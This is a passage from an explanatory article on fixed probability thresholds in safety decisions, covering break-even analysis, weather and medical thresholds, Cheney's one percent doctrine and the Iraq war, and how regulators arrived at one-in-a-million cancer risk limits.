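# Fixed probability thresholds for acting on risk estimates in safety decisions

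## What a probability threshold is and when a fixed one makes sense

A probability threshold is a number, such as 1% or one in a million, that someone sets in advance and later compares with an estimate of how likely some harm is. The comparison determines, for example, whether an airline grounds a type of aircraft or a doctor refers a patient. Regulators and companies use such thresholds in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight, flood planning and medicine, and researchers have proposed them for artificial intelligence (AI). The most famous is probably US Vice President Dick Cheney's rule that a 1% chance of a terrorist catastrophe calls for the same response as a certainty.

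Whether one probability threshold is enough to decide when to stop a dangerous activity depends mostly on the loss from stopping divided by the size of the harm. It also depends on whether anyone can estimate the probability well enough to compare it meaningfully with the threshold.

### Triggers and permission limits

An action trigger is a threshold above which somebody must do something, such as warn, halt or restrict. A permission limit is a threshold below which an activity may go ahead. "Stop if the risk is over 1%" and "go ahead only if the risk is under 1%" have the same effect when everyone agrees on the estimate, but not when there is no estimate or people dispute it. In those cases, the activity continues under an action trigger until whoever wants to stop it shows that the risk is high, while under a permission limit it waits until someone, usually the operator, shows that the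 risk is low.

Chemical law shows how much this can matter, even when the statute sets no numerical threshold. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, compared American and European rules in *Chemical Regulation* (2007). Under American law at the time, the Environmental Protection Agency generally had to demonstrate that a chemical posed a risk before restricting it. To make companies generate safety data, the agency first had to write a rule, which required showing that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that large amounts of it were reaching people or the environment. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the agency began its reviews in 1979, and by default they stayed there. The European Union's new law, REACH, generally required companies to show that their chemicals did no harm, and to obtain authorisation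 before using the most worrying ones.

The default can also differ between products within one legal system. In the EU, consumers must in most cases show that a product is dangerous, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of European Commission guidance. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions. For other products, the authorities may shift the burden to the producer when they take precautionary action, but only case by case.

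### The break-even probability

Where should the number sit? Suppose that a harm of size L will occur with probability p unless someone acts. Acting costs C, whether or not the harm was really on its way, and prevents a fraction e of it. If nobody acts, the expected loss is

pL

If someone acts, they pay C and still face whatever part of the harm the action fails to prevent:

C + p(1 − e)L

Acting is the cheaper course when C + p(1 − e)L is less than pL. Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL, and dividing by eL gives the rule:

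**act when p > C/(eL)**

The quantity on the right is the break-even probability, at which the expected harm prevented by acting exactly equals the cost of acting.

Weather forecasting has an early version of this rule, called the cost-loss model. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model back to a 1922 paper by Ångström. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits Thompson and Brier (1955) with showing that the rule gives the best results over a long run of decisions. The standard example is a road authority deciding whether to grit the roads on a cold night. The model assumes protection is complete, so e is 1 and the rule simplifies to p > C/L.

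The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer first described a treatment threshold for medicine in 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, and extended the idea in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They wrote B for the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H for the net harm of treating one who does not. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), so if the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. This rule is equivalent to the weather rule. A needless action wastes C, so H = C. A needed one saves eL but costs C, so B = eL − C. Substituting these values into 1/(1 + B/H) gives C/(eL).

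Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, include a treatment's effectiveness in the formula for the medical threshold and add a term for the patient's values. Their example is anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious and sometimes fatal bleeding. A patient who minds a bleed twice as much as a clot has a threshold twice as high as one who minds them equally, and better data on clots would not remove that difference.

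If a halt costs $2 billion and would entirely prevent a $200 billion harm (e = 1), the break-even probability is 2/200, or 1%. If the same halt would entirely prevent a $20 trillion harm, the break-even probability is 0.01%. If it would prevent only half of the $200 billion harm, the break-even probability is 2%.

If the 1% threshold were applied to the $20 trillion danger, the activity would continue at an estimated probability of 0.5%, even though the expected harm is $100 billion and stopping costs $2 billion. Applying the 0.01% threshold to the smaller danger would mean spending $2 billion at a probability of 0.1% to avert an expected $200 million in harm. A fixed threshold is right only where the ratio of cost to harm stays roughly constant across decisions.

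A single fixed threshold often doesn't suit every user, because the ratio of the cost of precautions to the loss they guard against (C/L) varies. The estimates Richardson collects for weather decisions differ more than tenfold. They include 0.03 for people drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 0.125 for winter road gritting. He concludes that nobody can choose a suitable threshold for a user without knowing that user's ratio. Even a plain forecast of "rain" contains a threshold. Carter points out that a forecaster who predicts whichever outcome is more likely is in effect using a threshold of 50%, which suits only a user whose precautions cost half as much as the loss.

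Doctors use an even wider range of thresholds. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how they may treat malaria, which kills quickly, even when it is not very probable, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

Within one kind of decision, though, a single number can work. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidance for family doctors whose patients have symptoms that might mean cancer. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated in April 2026) uses a threshold of 3%. If the chance that the symptoms come from cancer is higher, the patient should get an urgent referral or scan. The previous guideline had used a mixture of percentages, few of them below 5%. NICE wanted to catch more cancers, weighed the financial costs and clinical harms of referring more people, and settled on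 3%. It went lower for children and young people, without naming a figure, and did not apply the threshold to tests that a family doctor can routinely order, such as blood tests and chest X-rays. Both exceptions fit the formula, since a child has more years of life to lose and a blood test costs little. For the remaining patients, the referral and the disease are similar enough from patient to patient for one number to work roughly.

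### Where the formula needs care

Acting often carries its own risks. An evacuation can kill frail patients, and withdrawing a drug over a rare side effect leaves some people untreated. The formula can account for this if C includes the harm from acting as well as the money spent. But people tend to count the danger they are worried about more carefully than the harm from acting, which makes the threshold too low.

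The effectiveness e is also not always a fixed property of the action. A warning prevents harm only if people heed it, and false alarms make them less likely to heed later ones. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* presents a cost-loss model in which compliance depends on the probability at which forecasters issue warnings. If forecasters lower that probability, they warn of more storms but also raise more false alarms, so each warning protects fewer people. The threshold therefore affects e, which is needed to calculate the threshold.

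The simple formula leaves out the option of waiting for more information. The 1980 paper includes it by using two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats at once if it is above the upper one, and otherwise orders a test and decides based on the result. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks. The same reasoning supports a short pause to investigate before a permanent shutdown, because the pause is less disruptive and so has a lower break-even probability. But information is worth waiting for only if it can still change the outcome. The case for acting first is much stronger when irreversible harm could occur during the wait.

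The basic model also assumes a user who cares only about average expense over many occasions, as Richardson notes. A road authority that grits whenever the chance of ice exceeds its ratio will lose money on some nights but come out ahead over the winter. A one-off catastrophe doesn't offer repeated occasions over which to average the losses. Decision theorists can apply the same rule using utility instead of money, so that a ruinous loss counts for more than its monetary value. But someone has to choose the utilities, and reasonable people will choose differently.

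### Why fix a number anyway

One problem with working out the break-even probability afresh for every decision is that the answer can depend on who does it. Suppose that the $2 billion cost of the halt falls on a company, and that the company would bear only $10 billion of the $200 billion harm before going bankrupt. Its break-even probability is then 2/10, or 20%, while the figure for society as a whole is 1%. The company can reach 20% honestly if it counts only its own costs and losses.

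Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, drew on practice in other industries to explain what an organisation gains by committing to a limit in advance. The limit ties the risk estimate to a decision, which makes a worrying result harder to ignore. It also curbs motivated reasoning about what is acceptable. A company that has worked on a product for years has a strong incentive to accept a 2% risk if that is what the estimate turns out to be, but this is harder to justify if it has already written down a limit of 1%. A limit in common units, such as expected deaths, also lets an organisation put comparable effort into comparable dangers. Koessler and colleagues concede that good risk estimates could achieve this consistency without a threshold, so commitment is the stronger argument for having one.

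Koessler and colleagues also raise the most serious objection, which is that anyone who wants a particular decision can still get it by adjusting the estimate. An engineer under pressure cannot raise a fixed threshold from 1% to 2%, but may be able to find reasons to put the probability at 0.8%. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, that companies bring in outside assessors, or that separate assessors each estimate one step in the chain leading to the harm, without calculating the overall probability. These remedies require time and expertise, but without something like them a threshold may only move motivated reasoning from the decision to the estimate, where fewer people will see it.

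Outsiders can check whether a published probability threshold has been crossed if they can also see the risk estimate. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), however, AI developers mostly set limits on what their models can do instead of on the probability of harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the companies' reliance on internal tests makes it hard for anyone else to verify whether a model has crossed one of these limits.

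### What the estimate has to specify

A probability means little without its exposure period, which is the time, number of uses or number of people over which it is counted. Aviation regulators count per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, a failure exactly at that limit has about a 5% chance of happening each year, so the same risk sounds negligible only when stated per flight-hour. The choice of exposure period matters especially for de minimis risks, which a regulator treats as too small to require any action, because a short enough period can make almost any risk look that small.

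A threshold's strictness also depends on which harms it covers. US rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about as strict because the separate limits added up to 90 in a million.

A point estimate is a single number for a probability, without the range of values that the evidence allows. Suppose that analysts think the chance of an accident is probably 0.5%, but see one chance in ten that they have misunderstood the system and the true figure is 10%. Their best guess is below a 1% trigger, but the average over both possibilities is 1.45%, which is above it. The average is the figure to use in the break-even formula. Some decision-makers will want to be more cautious than the average implies. Carter considers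 an operator with little capital, who cannot survive a run of losses and so uses a confidence limit to act at lower forecast probabilities than the formula recommends. In his test on aviation decisions at Seattle, using five-hour forecasts of cloud height, this caution raised the average expense modestly, from 10.3% to 11.2% of the losses at stake.

Estimates are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen: of all the days with a 20% forecast of rain, it rains on a fifth. The rule "act when p exceeds C/L" depends on calibration. Richardson explains that forecasters can often correct poor calibration by relabelling their probabilities. If it rains on 20% of the days with a 10% forecast, users should read 10% as 20%. Relabelling requires a long record of forecasts and outcomes. Weather services add to theirs daily, but nobody has such a record for an accident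 that has never happened. An analyst who assigns a 0.5% probability to events that occur 2% of the time will always fall below a 1% threshold, and if the events are rare, it may be decades before anyone notices the error.

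## The one percent doctrine in American counter-terrorism

In November 2001, CIA director George Tenet and his staff briefed Dick Cheney and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, in the White House Situation Room about a meeting between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists. The meeting had taken place in Kandahar, Afghanistan, a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. The journalist Ron Suskind described the briefing in a 2006 book and read the passage aloud in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build or develop a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it ...". He added that it was "not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence".

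Nuclear terrorism had never happened, so analysts had no record to calibrate estimates of its probability against. Suskind writes in *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway* that America had to find a new way to deal with what Cheney called a "low-probability, high-impact event". Cheney's solution was to make the response depend as little as possible on the estimated probability.

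Suskind's reporting is the source for both the usual wording of Cheney's remark and the claim that it guided the administration for years. Officials disputed parts of his book that did not concern the November briefing. John McLaughlin, a former acting director of the CIA, rejected Suskind's view that the captured al-Qaeda operative Abu Zubaydah was a minor figure. Former officials also questioned his account of how close al-Qaeda had come to releasing cyanide gas in the New York subway in 2003.

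### What the 1% referred to

The chance that the scientists were "helping" depended heavily on what counted as help. ExportControls.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* reports that one of them, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, gave information about the effects of nuclear weapons and the infrastructure needed to make them. On a loose definition, the probability was therefore close to 100%. But Pakistani officials said that the two scientists lacked the specific know-how to help build a bomb, and one put the chance that they had handed over nuclear arms at less than zero. Other Pakistani officials warned against taking such denials at face value.

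Even with help on a weapon, al-Qaeda would still have needed nuclear material, a working device and a way to deliver it before it could cause a nuclear explosion in an American city. If the chance of help was 1% and the chance that help would lead to an attack was 5%, the chance of an attack by this route was 0.05%. Cheney also gave no exposure period, so it is unclear whether the danger was supposed to last a month or a decade.

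Later versions of the rule applied the 1% to different events. In *Doctrinal Errors*, published in The American Prospect, Suskind said the remark was essentially about terrorists having received weapons of mass destruction. In *Has life in America gotten any safer since 9/11?*, a reviewer for The Christian Science Monitor took it to refer to a terrorist plot with a 1% chance of success. The same evidence could put one of these above 1% and the other far below it.

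### Treating 1% as 100%

Under the break-even rule, a response that would entirely prevent a harm is worthwhile only if it costs less than the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A government facing a 1% chance of a $1 trillion attack should therefore spend at most $10 billion to prevent it. Cheney's rule treats the 1% as 100%, so it could justify spending $900 billion. Treating a threat as certain overstates its probability a hundredfold at 1%, tenfold at 10% and twofold at 50%, so the rule distorts decisions most for the improbable threats it was meant for.

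An ordinary 1% threshold doesn't have this effect if whoever sets it has weighed a particular action. NICE, for example, chose its 3% threshold for suspected cancer with urgent referrals in mind. Cheney's 1% wasn't tied to a particular response, so it could lead to a few interviews or to a war.

People may reasonably dread one enormous disaster more than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents. In *Precaution Against Terrorism*, Stern and Wiener (2006) give the example of a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people, which amounts to 5,000 expected deaths a year. They suggest that the public might find this worse than 5,000 separate deaths, or perhaps even 50,000. Even that higher figure is only ten times the expected deaths, while treating the attack as certain means counting all 500,000, which is a hundred times the expected deaths.

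The rule also removes most of the reason to improve an estimate. If officials respond the same way at 1% and at 90%, evidence that moves the estimate between those values cannot change what they do. Only evidence that lowers it below 1% matters, and such evidence can be almost impossible to get. Suppose officials see a 20% chance that a country is hiding weapons, and inspectors then find nothing. By Bayes' theorem, the estimate falls below 1% only if the inspectors had less than about a 4% chance of missing weapons that were really there. If officials start at 90%, that chance has to be below about 0.1%, and no inspection of a large and secretive country is that reliable.

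Many unrelated threats can also reach 1% at the same time. A government that faces 100 threats, each with a 1% chance of being real, should expect about one to be real, but the rule calls for a full response to all 100. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives an example in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2008), his London Review of Books review of a book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. American officials suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding target coordinates in the pixels of ordinary pictures. Large numbers of soldiers were sent to Grand Central Station in New York at various times in 2003, and nothing came of the suspicion. A government with limited soldiers and money has to rank such threats, which it cannot do while treating them all as certain.

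The worst problem arises when the response carries its own risk. In October 2002, as the Senate prepared to debate war with Iraq, the CIA (2002) declassified part of a closed hearing. Senator Carl Levin had asked how likely Saddam Hussein was to start an attack with weapons of mass destruction if he did not feel threatened, and a senior intelligence official answered that the likelihood was low for the foreseeable future. Levin then asked how likely Saddam was to use chemical or biological weapons if the United States attacked first. "Pretty high, in my view," the official said. Tenet (2002) added the next day, in *Statement by DCI George Tenet, October 8, 2002*, that the danger would grow as Iraq's arsenal did.

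A "pretty high" probability is far above 1%, and a "low" one may well be above it too. Someone who followed Cheney's rule consistently would therefore have to treat an attack as certain whether or not the United States invaded, and could choose between the two options only by comparing the probabilities.

### The decision to invade Iraq

In September 2002 the administration adopted a National Security Strategy that called for action against threats "before they are fully formed", even where the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Stern and Wiener compare this with the precautionary principle in environmental policy, under which lack of proof does not excuse inaction against a serious danger. The public record does not support the broader claim, made in the publicity for Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine*, that the doctrine "has driven everything", including the wars in Afghanistan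 and Iraq.

They also describe how American officials shifted the burden of proof. In December 2002 the White House press secretary said that it lay with Saddam Hussein, and Secretary of State Colin Powell made this central to his speech to the United Nations two months later. Iraq was in the position of a chemical company that has to show its product is safe, but it had no convincing way to do so. Disclosing some weapons would have raised suspicion that Saddam was hiding more, and when he denied having any, he appeared to be stonewalling. This resembles Cheney's reasoning but does not depend on a figure of 1%.

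Officials would have believed that Iraq had weapons even with a much higher threshold. The US Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence that it was likely to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme but still thought that Iraq was pursuing at least a limited effort.

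The analysts knew much less about what Saddam would do with his weapons, and had low confidence in their judgments about whether he would secretly attack the American homeland or, in desperation, share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda. Iraq was a terrorist danger to the United States only if he might do one or the other. If the doctrine affected the decision, it was probably on these questions, where officials had suspicions but little evidence.

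The WMD Commission (2005), chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, told President George W. Bush that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country on behalf of the American government. It found no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991, no biological weapons stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones.

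The WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq traces how the analysts went wrong. They began with a reasonable suspicion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, since Saddam had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before. Over time they came to presume that it did, and began to require evidence that it did not. When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies concluded that they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but when Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts took this as a cover story.

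The commission found no evidence that political pressure had caused these errors, and analysts universally denied that it had. This does not settle whether Cheney's rule influenced the decision to go to war, because the commission's charter did not cover how policymakers used the intelligence. The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* quotes a footnote in which the commission's members acknowledged this limit. A later Senate inquiry compared officials' public statements with what the agencies had told them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the senators found that the intelligence supported many of the general statements about Iraq's weapons, but that officials had sometimes expressed more certainty than the analysts.

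The doctrine hardly matters in some explanations of the war. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Stern and Wiener quote, argued that the danger was too remote to justify the effort even on the inflated estimates. He thought the war made sense only as part of a larger project to bring democracy and stability to the Middle East. Waldron believes the real purpose was to show what happens to governments that defy the United States. Precautionary reasoning was plainly part of the public case for war, but it is Suskind's interpretation that Cheney's remark led to the decision.

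A better threshold would not have corrected the estimates. An official who was 90% sure that Iraq had dangerous weapons could have justified acting under almost any threshold, including one from a careful break-even calculation. The overestimate was partly a reaction to earlier underestimates. Stern and Wiener cite a list of 11 cases, from the Soviet Union in 1949 to Libya in 2003, in which a weapons programme proved more advanced than American intelligence had thought. The list includes Iraq in 1991.

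Analysts can also have a personal reason to exaggerate. The retired Israeli general Shlomo Brom observed that people treat an analyst as a hero if a bleak warning comes true and pay little attention if it does not. An analyst who fears blame for missing an attack is therefore tempted to overstate the risk, whereas a company that wants to keep operating might understate it.

### Counting the costs of the response

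Sunstein's main objection to the doctrine is that the response can itself do harm. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein (2007) looks for a course between neglect and overreaction, and points out that precautions create "substitute risks", which are dangers they cause or increase. As City Journal's *Worst-Case Scenarios* summarises his argument, a war meant to prevent another September 11 may go on for years and inflame enough people to create more terrorists. Sunstein also thinks the vividness of the attacks distorted people's sense of how probable another one was.

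Stern and Wiener make a similar case in more detail. They would weigh the reduction in danger and any side benefits of acting against the costs and new risks. An uncertain threat can therefore justify action if the expected benefit is large enough, while a real one may not if the response is harmful enough. In the break-even formula, a war that increased the chance of an attack would have a negative effectiveness e, so even a certain threat could not justify it on these grounds.

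A rough calculation suggests how much the case for invading Iraq depended on the cost of the war. In their tables, Stern and Wiener value an American life at $6.5 million, so an attack that killed 500,000 people would cause a loss of $3.25 trillion. In 2002 the economist William Nordhaus forecast that the war would cost $99 billion over a decade if it was short and went well, and $1.9 trillion if it dragged on. If the war removed the danger completely, its cost would equal the expected loss it prevented if the probability of such an attack was about 3% in the first case and 59% in the second.

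A 1% chance of attack per year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade, so on these figures the short war would be worth fighting but the long one would not. If 1% was the total probability for the decade, neither war would be worth fighting. These figures are biased in favour of the war because Nordhaus left out casualties.

The administration appeared to expect a cost of under $100 billion, and a month before the invasion Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld predicted that the war would last between six days and six months. By mid-2005 the United States had spent more than $150 billion. Independent researchers had counted about 24,000 civilian deaths by then, and a household survey published in *The Lancet* in October 2004 had estimated the toll at around 100,000. The economists Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec estimated the total cost up to 2005, including a money value for deaths and injuries,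 at $428 billion, and the costs avoided by removing Saddam at $116 billion. American troops stayed until 2011, so the final cost was much higher.

Even analysts who estimated the war's effects beforehand could be badly wrong. The economists Davis and colleagues forecast 35,000 deaths from the war over about 30 years, but Wallsten and Kosec's figures show about 32,000 in the first two or three. Tandon (2025) reported in *Cheney shaped US like no other VP. Until he didn't* that both major American parties largely rejected Cheney's views by the time he died in November 2025.

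In *Beyond Cheneyism and Snowdenism* (2016), Sunstein accepts that officials often cannot specify the costs or benefits of a security measure. He suggests using break-even analysis to work out how likely or how large the harm would have to be for the measure to be worthwhile. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have applied tests of this kind to American homeland security spending. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year and would stop half of all attacks, each of which would do $100 million of damage. It pays for itself only if there would otherwise be at least 20 attacks a year. Officials who cannot estimate the number of attacks precisely may still be able to tell whether 20 is plausible.

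Sunstein also endorses a limited use of maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, to eliminate or reduce the very worst dangers. But he warns that maximin is especially problematic when the goods at stake, such as security and privacy, cannot be measured on a common scale.

The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* argues that cost-benefit analysis is useful even when the probabilities are uncertain, because it brings all the potential costs into the debate. A defender of Cheney could object that such uncertainty makes the analysis impossible. Stern and Wiener wanted to make the analysis compulsory, and proposed a review of counter-terrorism measures similar to the one the White House already conducted for health and environmental rules.

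### When acting at 1% is sound

Cheney was right that officials should not wait for a preponderance of evidence, the standard of proof in American civil trials. That standard requires a probability of more than 50%, which is far too high a threshold when the harm is vast and the response is cheap. If there were a 1% chance of an attack that would cost $3.25 trillion, a government could justify spending up to $32.5 billion on a response that was sure to work.

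Many useful responses cost far less than that. On 1 December 2001, Tenet flew secretly to Pakistan to follow up on the scientists. If such inquiries cost $30 million and would prevent the attack, they would be worthwhile even at a probability of one in 100,000. The case for inquiring is therefore very strong at 1%, and does not depend on treating 1% as certainty.

Drastic action at 1% is harder to defend, but there is an argument for it when the danger is growing. Kenneth Pollack, an analyst who supported the invasion of Iraq, argued that the choice was between a war that would do significant harm now and one that would do unimaginable harm later, once Saddam had a nuclear weapon. If that was right, waiting for better evidence was dangerous. Stern and Wiener object that the same argument would allow attacks on countries that cannot currently strike, based on guesses about their future plans.

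Supporters of action on climate change have borrowed Cheney's rule. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reported that the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman had endorsed it for climate policy, and criticized him for not mentioning Sunstein's book, in which Sunstein rejects this kind of precaution for both terrorism and climate change. Stern and Wiener had already noticed that the political sides switch positions on precaution between the two subjects. The Bush administration cited incomplete scientific knowledge as a reason not to join the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and then went to war on less certain evidence.

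Climate policy fits the break-even rule better than the invasion did, since a government can cut emissions a little or a lot and adjust as it learns more. A 1% chance of catastrophic warming could justify considerable spending, though not as much as a certainty would. How much is justified also depends on whose losses count. Sunstein defended the American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol by counting only American costs and benefits, while conceding that this may be morally inappropriate. Waldron criticised him for giving too little attention to people in poorer countries, such as Bangladesh, where rising seas could flood much of the land.

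## How regulators of chemicals and nuclear plants chose their numbers

Regulators of chemicals and nuclear plants settled on their numbers over decades, and some published their reasons, whereas Cheney's 1% came from a remark in a briefing. Their best-known number is a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer, which American agencies have applied to food, pesticides and hazardous waste. Nobody derived that figure, though scientists can calculate what dose of a chemical corresponds to it if they make enough assumptions.

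### From one in 100 million to one in a million

The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to American food law in 1958, barred any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. In the 1960s Congress made an exception for drugs given to farm animals, provided the drugs left "no residue" in human food, which in practice meant none that chemists could detect.

Rodricks, in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, recalls objecting to this approach in 1974 as a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A potent carcinogen could be legal at a higher level than a weak one because it was harder to detect. The FDA also relied on detection limits for aflatoxin, a mould toxin found in peanuts. By 1972 chemists could detect it at a fifteenth of the level the agency had first allowed, and applying the new detection limit strictly would have ruled out a very large part of the peanut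 crop.

Mantel and Bryan (1961) pointed out in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* that no experiment can prove a risk is zero. If none of 100 mice given a chemical develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5%, because a risk of that size would produce no tumours in 100 mice about 1% of the time. By the same standard, showing directly that the risk was below 1 in 100 million would take about 460 million tumour-free mice.

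They therefore extrapolated from measurable risks to risks too small to measure. They assumed that risk follows the tail of a bell curve, and that each tenfold cut in the dose moves the risk one standard deviation further out. A risk of 4.5% lies 1.695 standard deviations below the middle of the curve, and a risk of 1 in 100 million lies 5.612 below it. The difference is 3.917, so the dose has to fall by a factor of 10^3.917, or about 8,300. A company that tested 1,000 mice without finding a tumour would need to cut the dose only about 1,000-fold, which gave companies a reason to test more mice.

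Mantel and Bryan said openly that they had chosen arbitrary values for the slope of the curve, the level of statistical assurance (99%) and the target risk (1 in 100 million, which they called "virtual safety"). According to Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, when Mantel was asked how he had chosen the target, he replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat." Kelly was a toxicology consultant who thought the later standard made cleaning up waste sites needlessly expensive.

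In 1973 the FDA proposed a rule for animal drugs that used Mantel and Bryan's figure of one in 100 million, which it called "arbitrary but conservative". In the final rule, in 1977, it raised the permitted risk to one in a million. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* includes extracts from the agency's notices explaining the change. Many commenters had argued that the original figure was unnecessarily strict, and the FDA agreed that it was too limiting for the small gain in public health. The agency wanted the highest level that would not significantly increase the risk of cancer, so that carcinogenic drugs and additives could stay in use. Outsiders had suggested levels from one in 20,000 to one in 100 million. The FDA found it hard to choose between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and took the stricter level.

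Rodricks credits the idea to Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's general counsel, and describes the number as a policy choice rather than a scientific one. Kelly says the agency received only two comments on its proposal, which is hard to reconcile with the FDA's own account.

The model used to estimate the risk could matter more than the threshold. In the example of 100 tumour-free mice, Mantel and Bryan's method with a limit of one in a million gives a safe dose of about 1/1,100 of the tested dose. But researchers showed that this method could underestimate the risk at low doses, and the FDA switched to a linear model, in which halving the dose halves the risk. Starting from a 4.5% risk at the tested dose, the linear model gives a safe dose of 1/45,000 of the tested dose for the same limit. A limit of one in a million is stricter under the linear model than one in 100 million was under Mantel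 and Bryan's method.

The FDA reissued the rule in 1987, defining "no residue" as the concentration in the total diet that corresponds to "a maximum lifetime risk of cancer in the test animals" of one in a million, as the FDA later quoted it. Regulators assume that this risk to the animals carries over to people. According to *FDA "Sensitivity of the Method" final rule*, the agency found a "clear consensus" that risks of about one in a million were insignificant, and less agreement about higher risks. eCFR's *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987) shows that the 1987 provisions were still in force in August 2026.

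The number did affect decisions. Farmers had long given cattle diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, to make them grow faster. Doctors had also prescribed it to pregnant women, some of whose daughters later developed a rare cancer. In 1979 the FDA ended its use in animals, partly because the residues in food did not meet the new criteria.

### From screening level to target

The FDA had intended a risk of one in a million as a screening level, below which it would not look further. Kelly argues that other agencies gradually turned this level into the maximum risk they would accept. She compares this to setting a speed limit of one mile per hour because a car moving that slowly is practically standing still.

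She asked officials, campaigners and former heads of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) where the number came from, and none could give a source. One thought it was the chance of being hit by lightning. Another had assumed that "one-in-a-million sounded like such a nice phrase".

The EPA's 1990 rules for hazardous waste sites treat an added lifetime cancer risk between one in a million and one in 10,000 as generally acceptable. One in a million is the starting point for discussion, and officials may accept a risk above one in 10,000 in some circumstances. An EPA lawyer who helped draft the rules explained that a single strict limit would have eliminated many possible remedies before anyone could compare their merits. The range lets officials consider costs and local conditions, but it also means two sites with the same estimated risk can get different treatment.

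Federal agencies often accepted more risk than the one-in-a-million standard implied. Travis and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, collected the risk estimates behind 132 regulatory decisions. Kelly reports their conclusion that agencies actually accepted a risk of about one in 10,000. Travis and colleagues also note that the agencies' methods generally overestimated individual risk, so the true risks were probably lower.

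A risk of one in a million can be a workable threshold for deciding which risks to examine but far too low for deciding which factories to close. *It's a question of balance* (Ochert, 2000) describes a bill, considered by Congress in about 1990, that would have immediately shut down any factory causing an extra lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. The risk analyst John Graham was appalled, and pointed out that the chance of being hit by a falling aeroplane was four times as high. About one American in three develops cancer anyway, so the bill could have closed a factory for raising someone's risk from 33.3333% to 33.3334%.

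### The benzene decision

In 1980, the Supreme Court struck down a limit that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had set on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. It ruled that OSHA had to find a significant risk before it could regulate. OSHA had tried to reduce workers' exposure to carcinogens as far as technology allowed. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* explains that the agency had not considered whether the actual concentrations posed a significant risk.

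Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant. He wrote that a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. These figures differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens did not say where the line fell between them. He added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket".

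The examples also use different exposure periods, since one concerns a single drink and the other regular inhalation. Someone who drinks eight glasses of water a day for 70 years drinks about 204,000 glasses. At one in a billion per glass, the court's example of a plainly insignificant risk adds up to a lifetime risk of about 2 in 10,000, which is 200 times the FDA's limit and above the EPA's usual range.

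OSHA took the higher figure, which the legal opinion had offered as an illustration, as a guide. It has since treated one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life as a significant risk. Mantel and Bryan's illustration had become a working threshold in much the same way.

### The British zones of tolerability

The figure of one in a million also appears in the history of nuclear safety. In 1950, a committee advising the US Atomic Energy Commission worried that some reactors might run out of control and explode. According to Nuclear News (2021), the committee said its concerns would be dispelled by evidence that the chance of disaster was one in a million.

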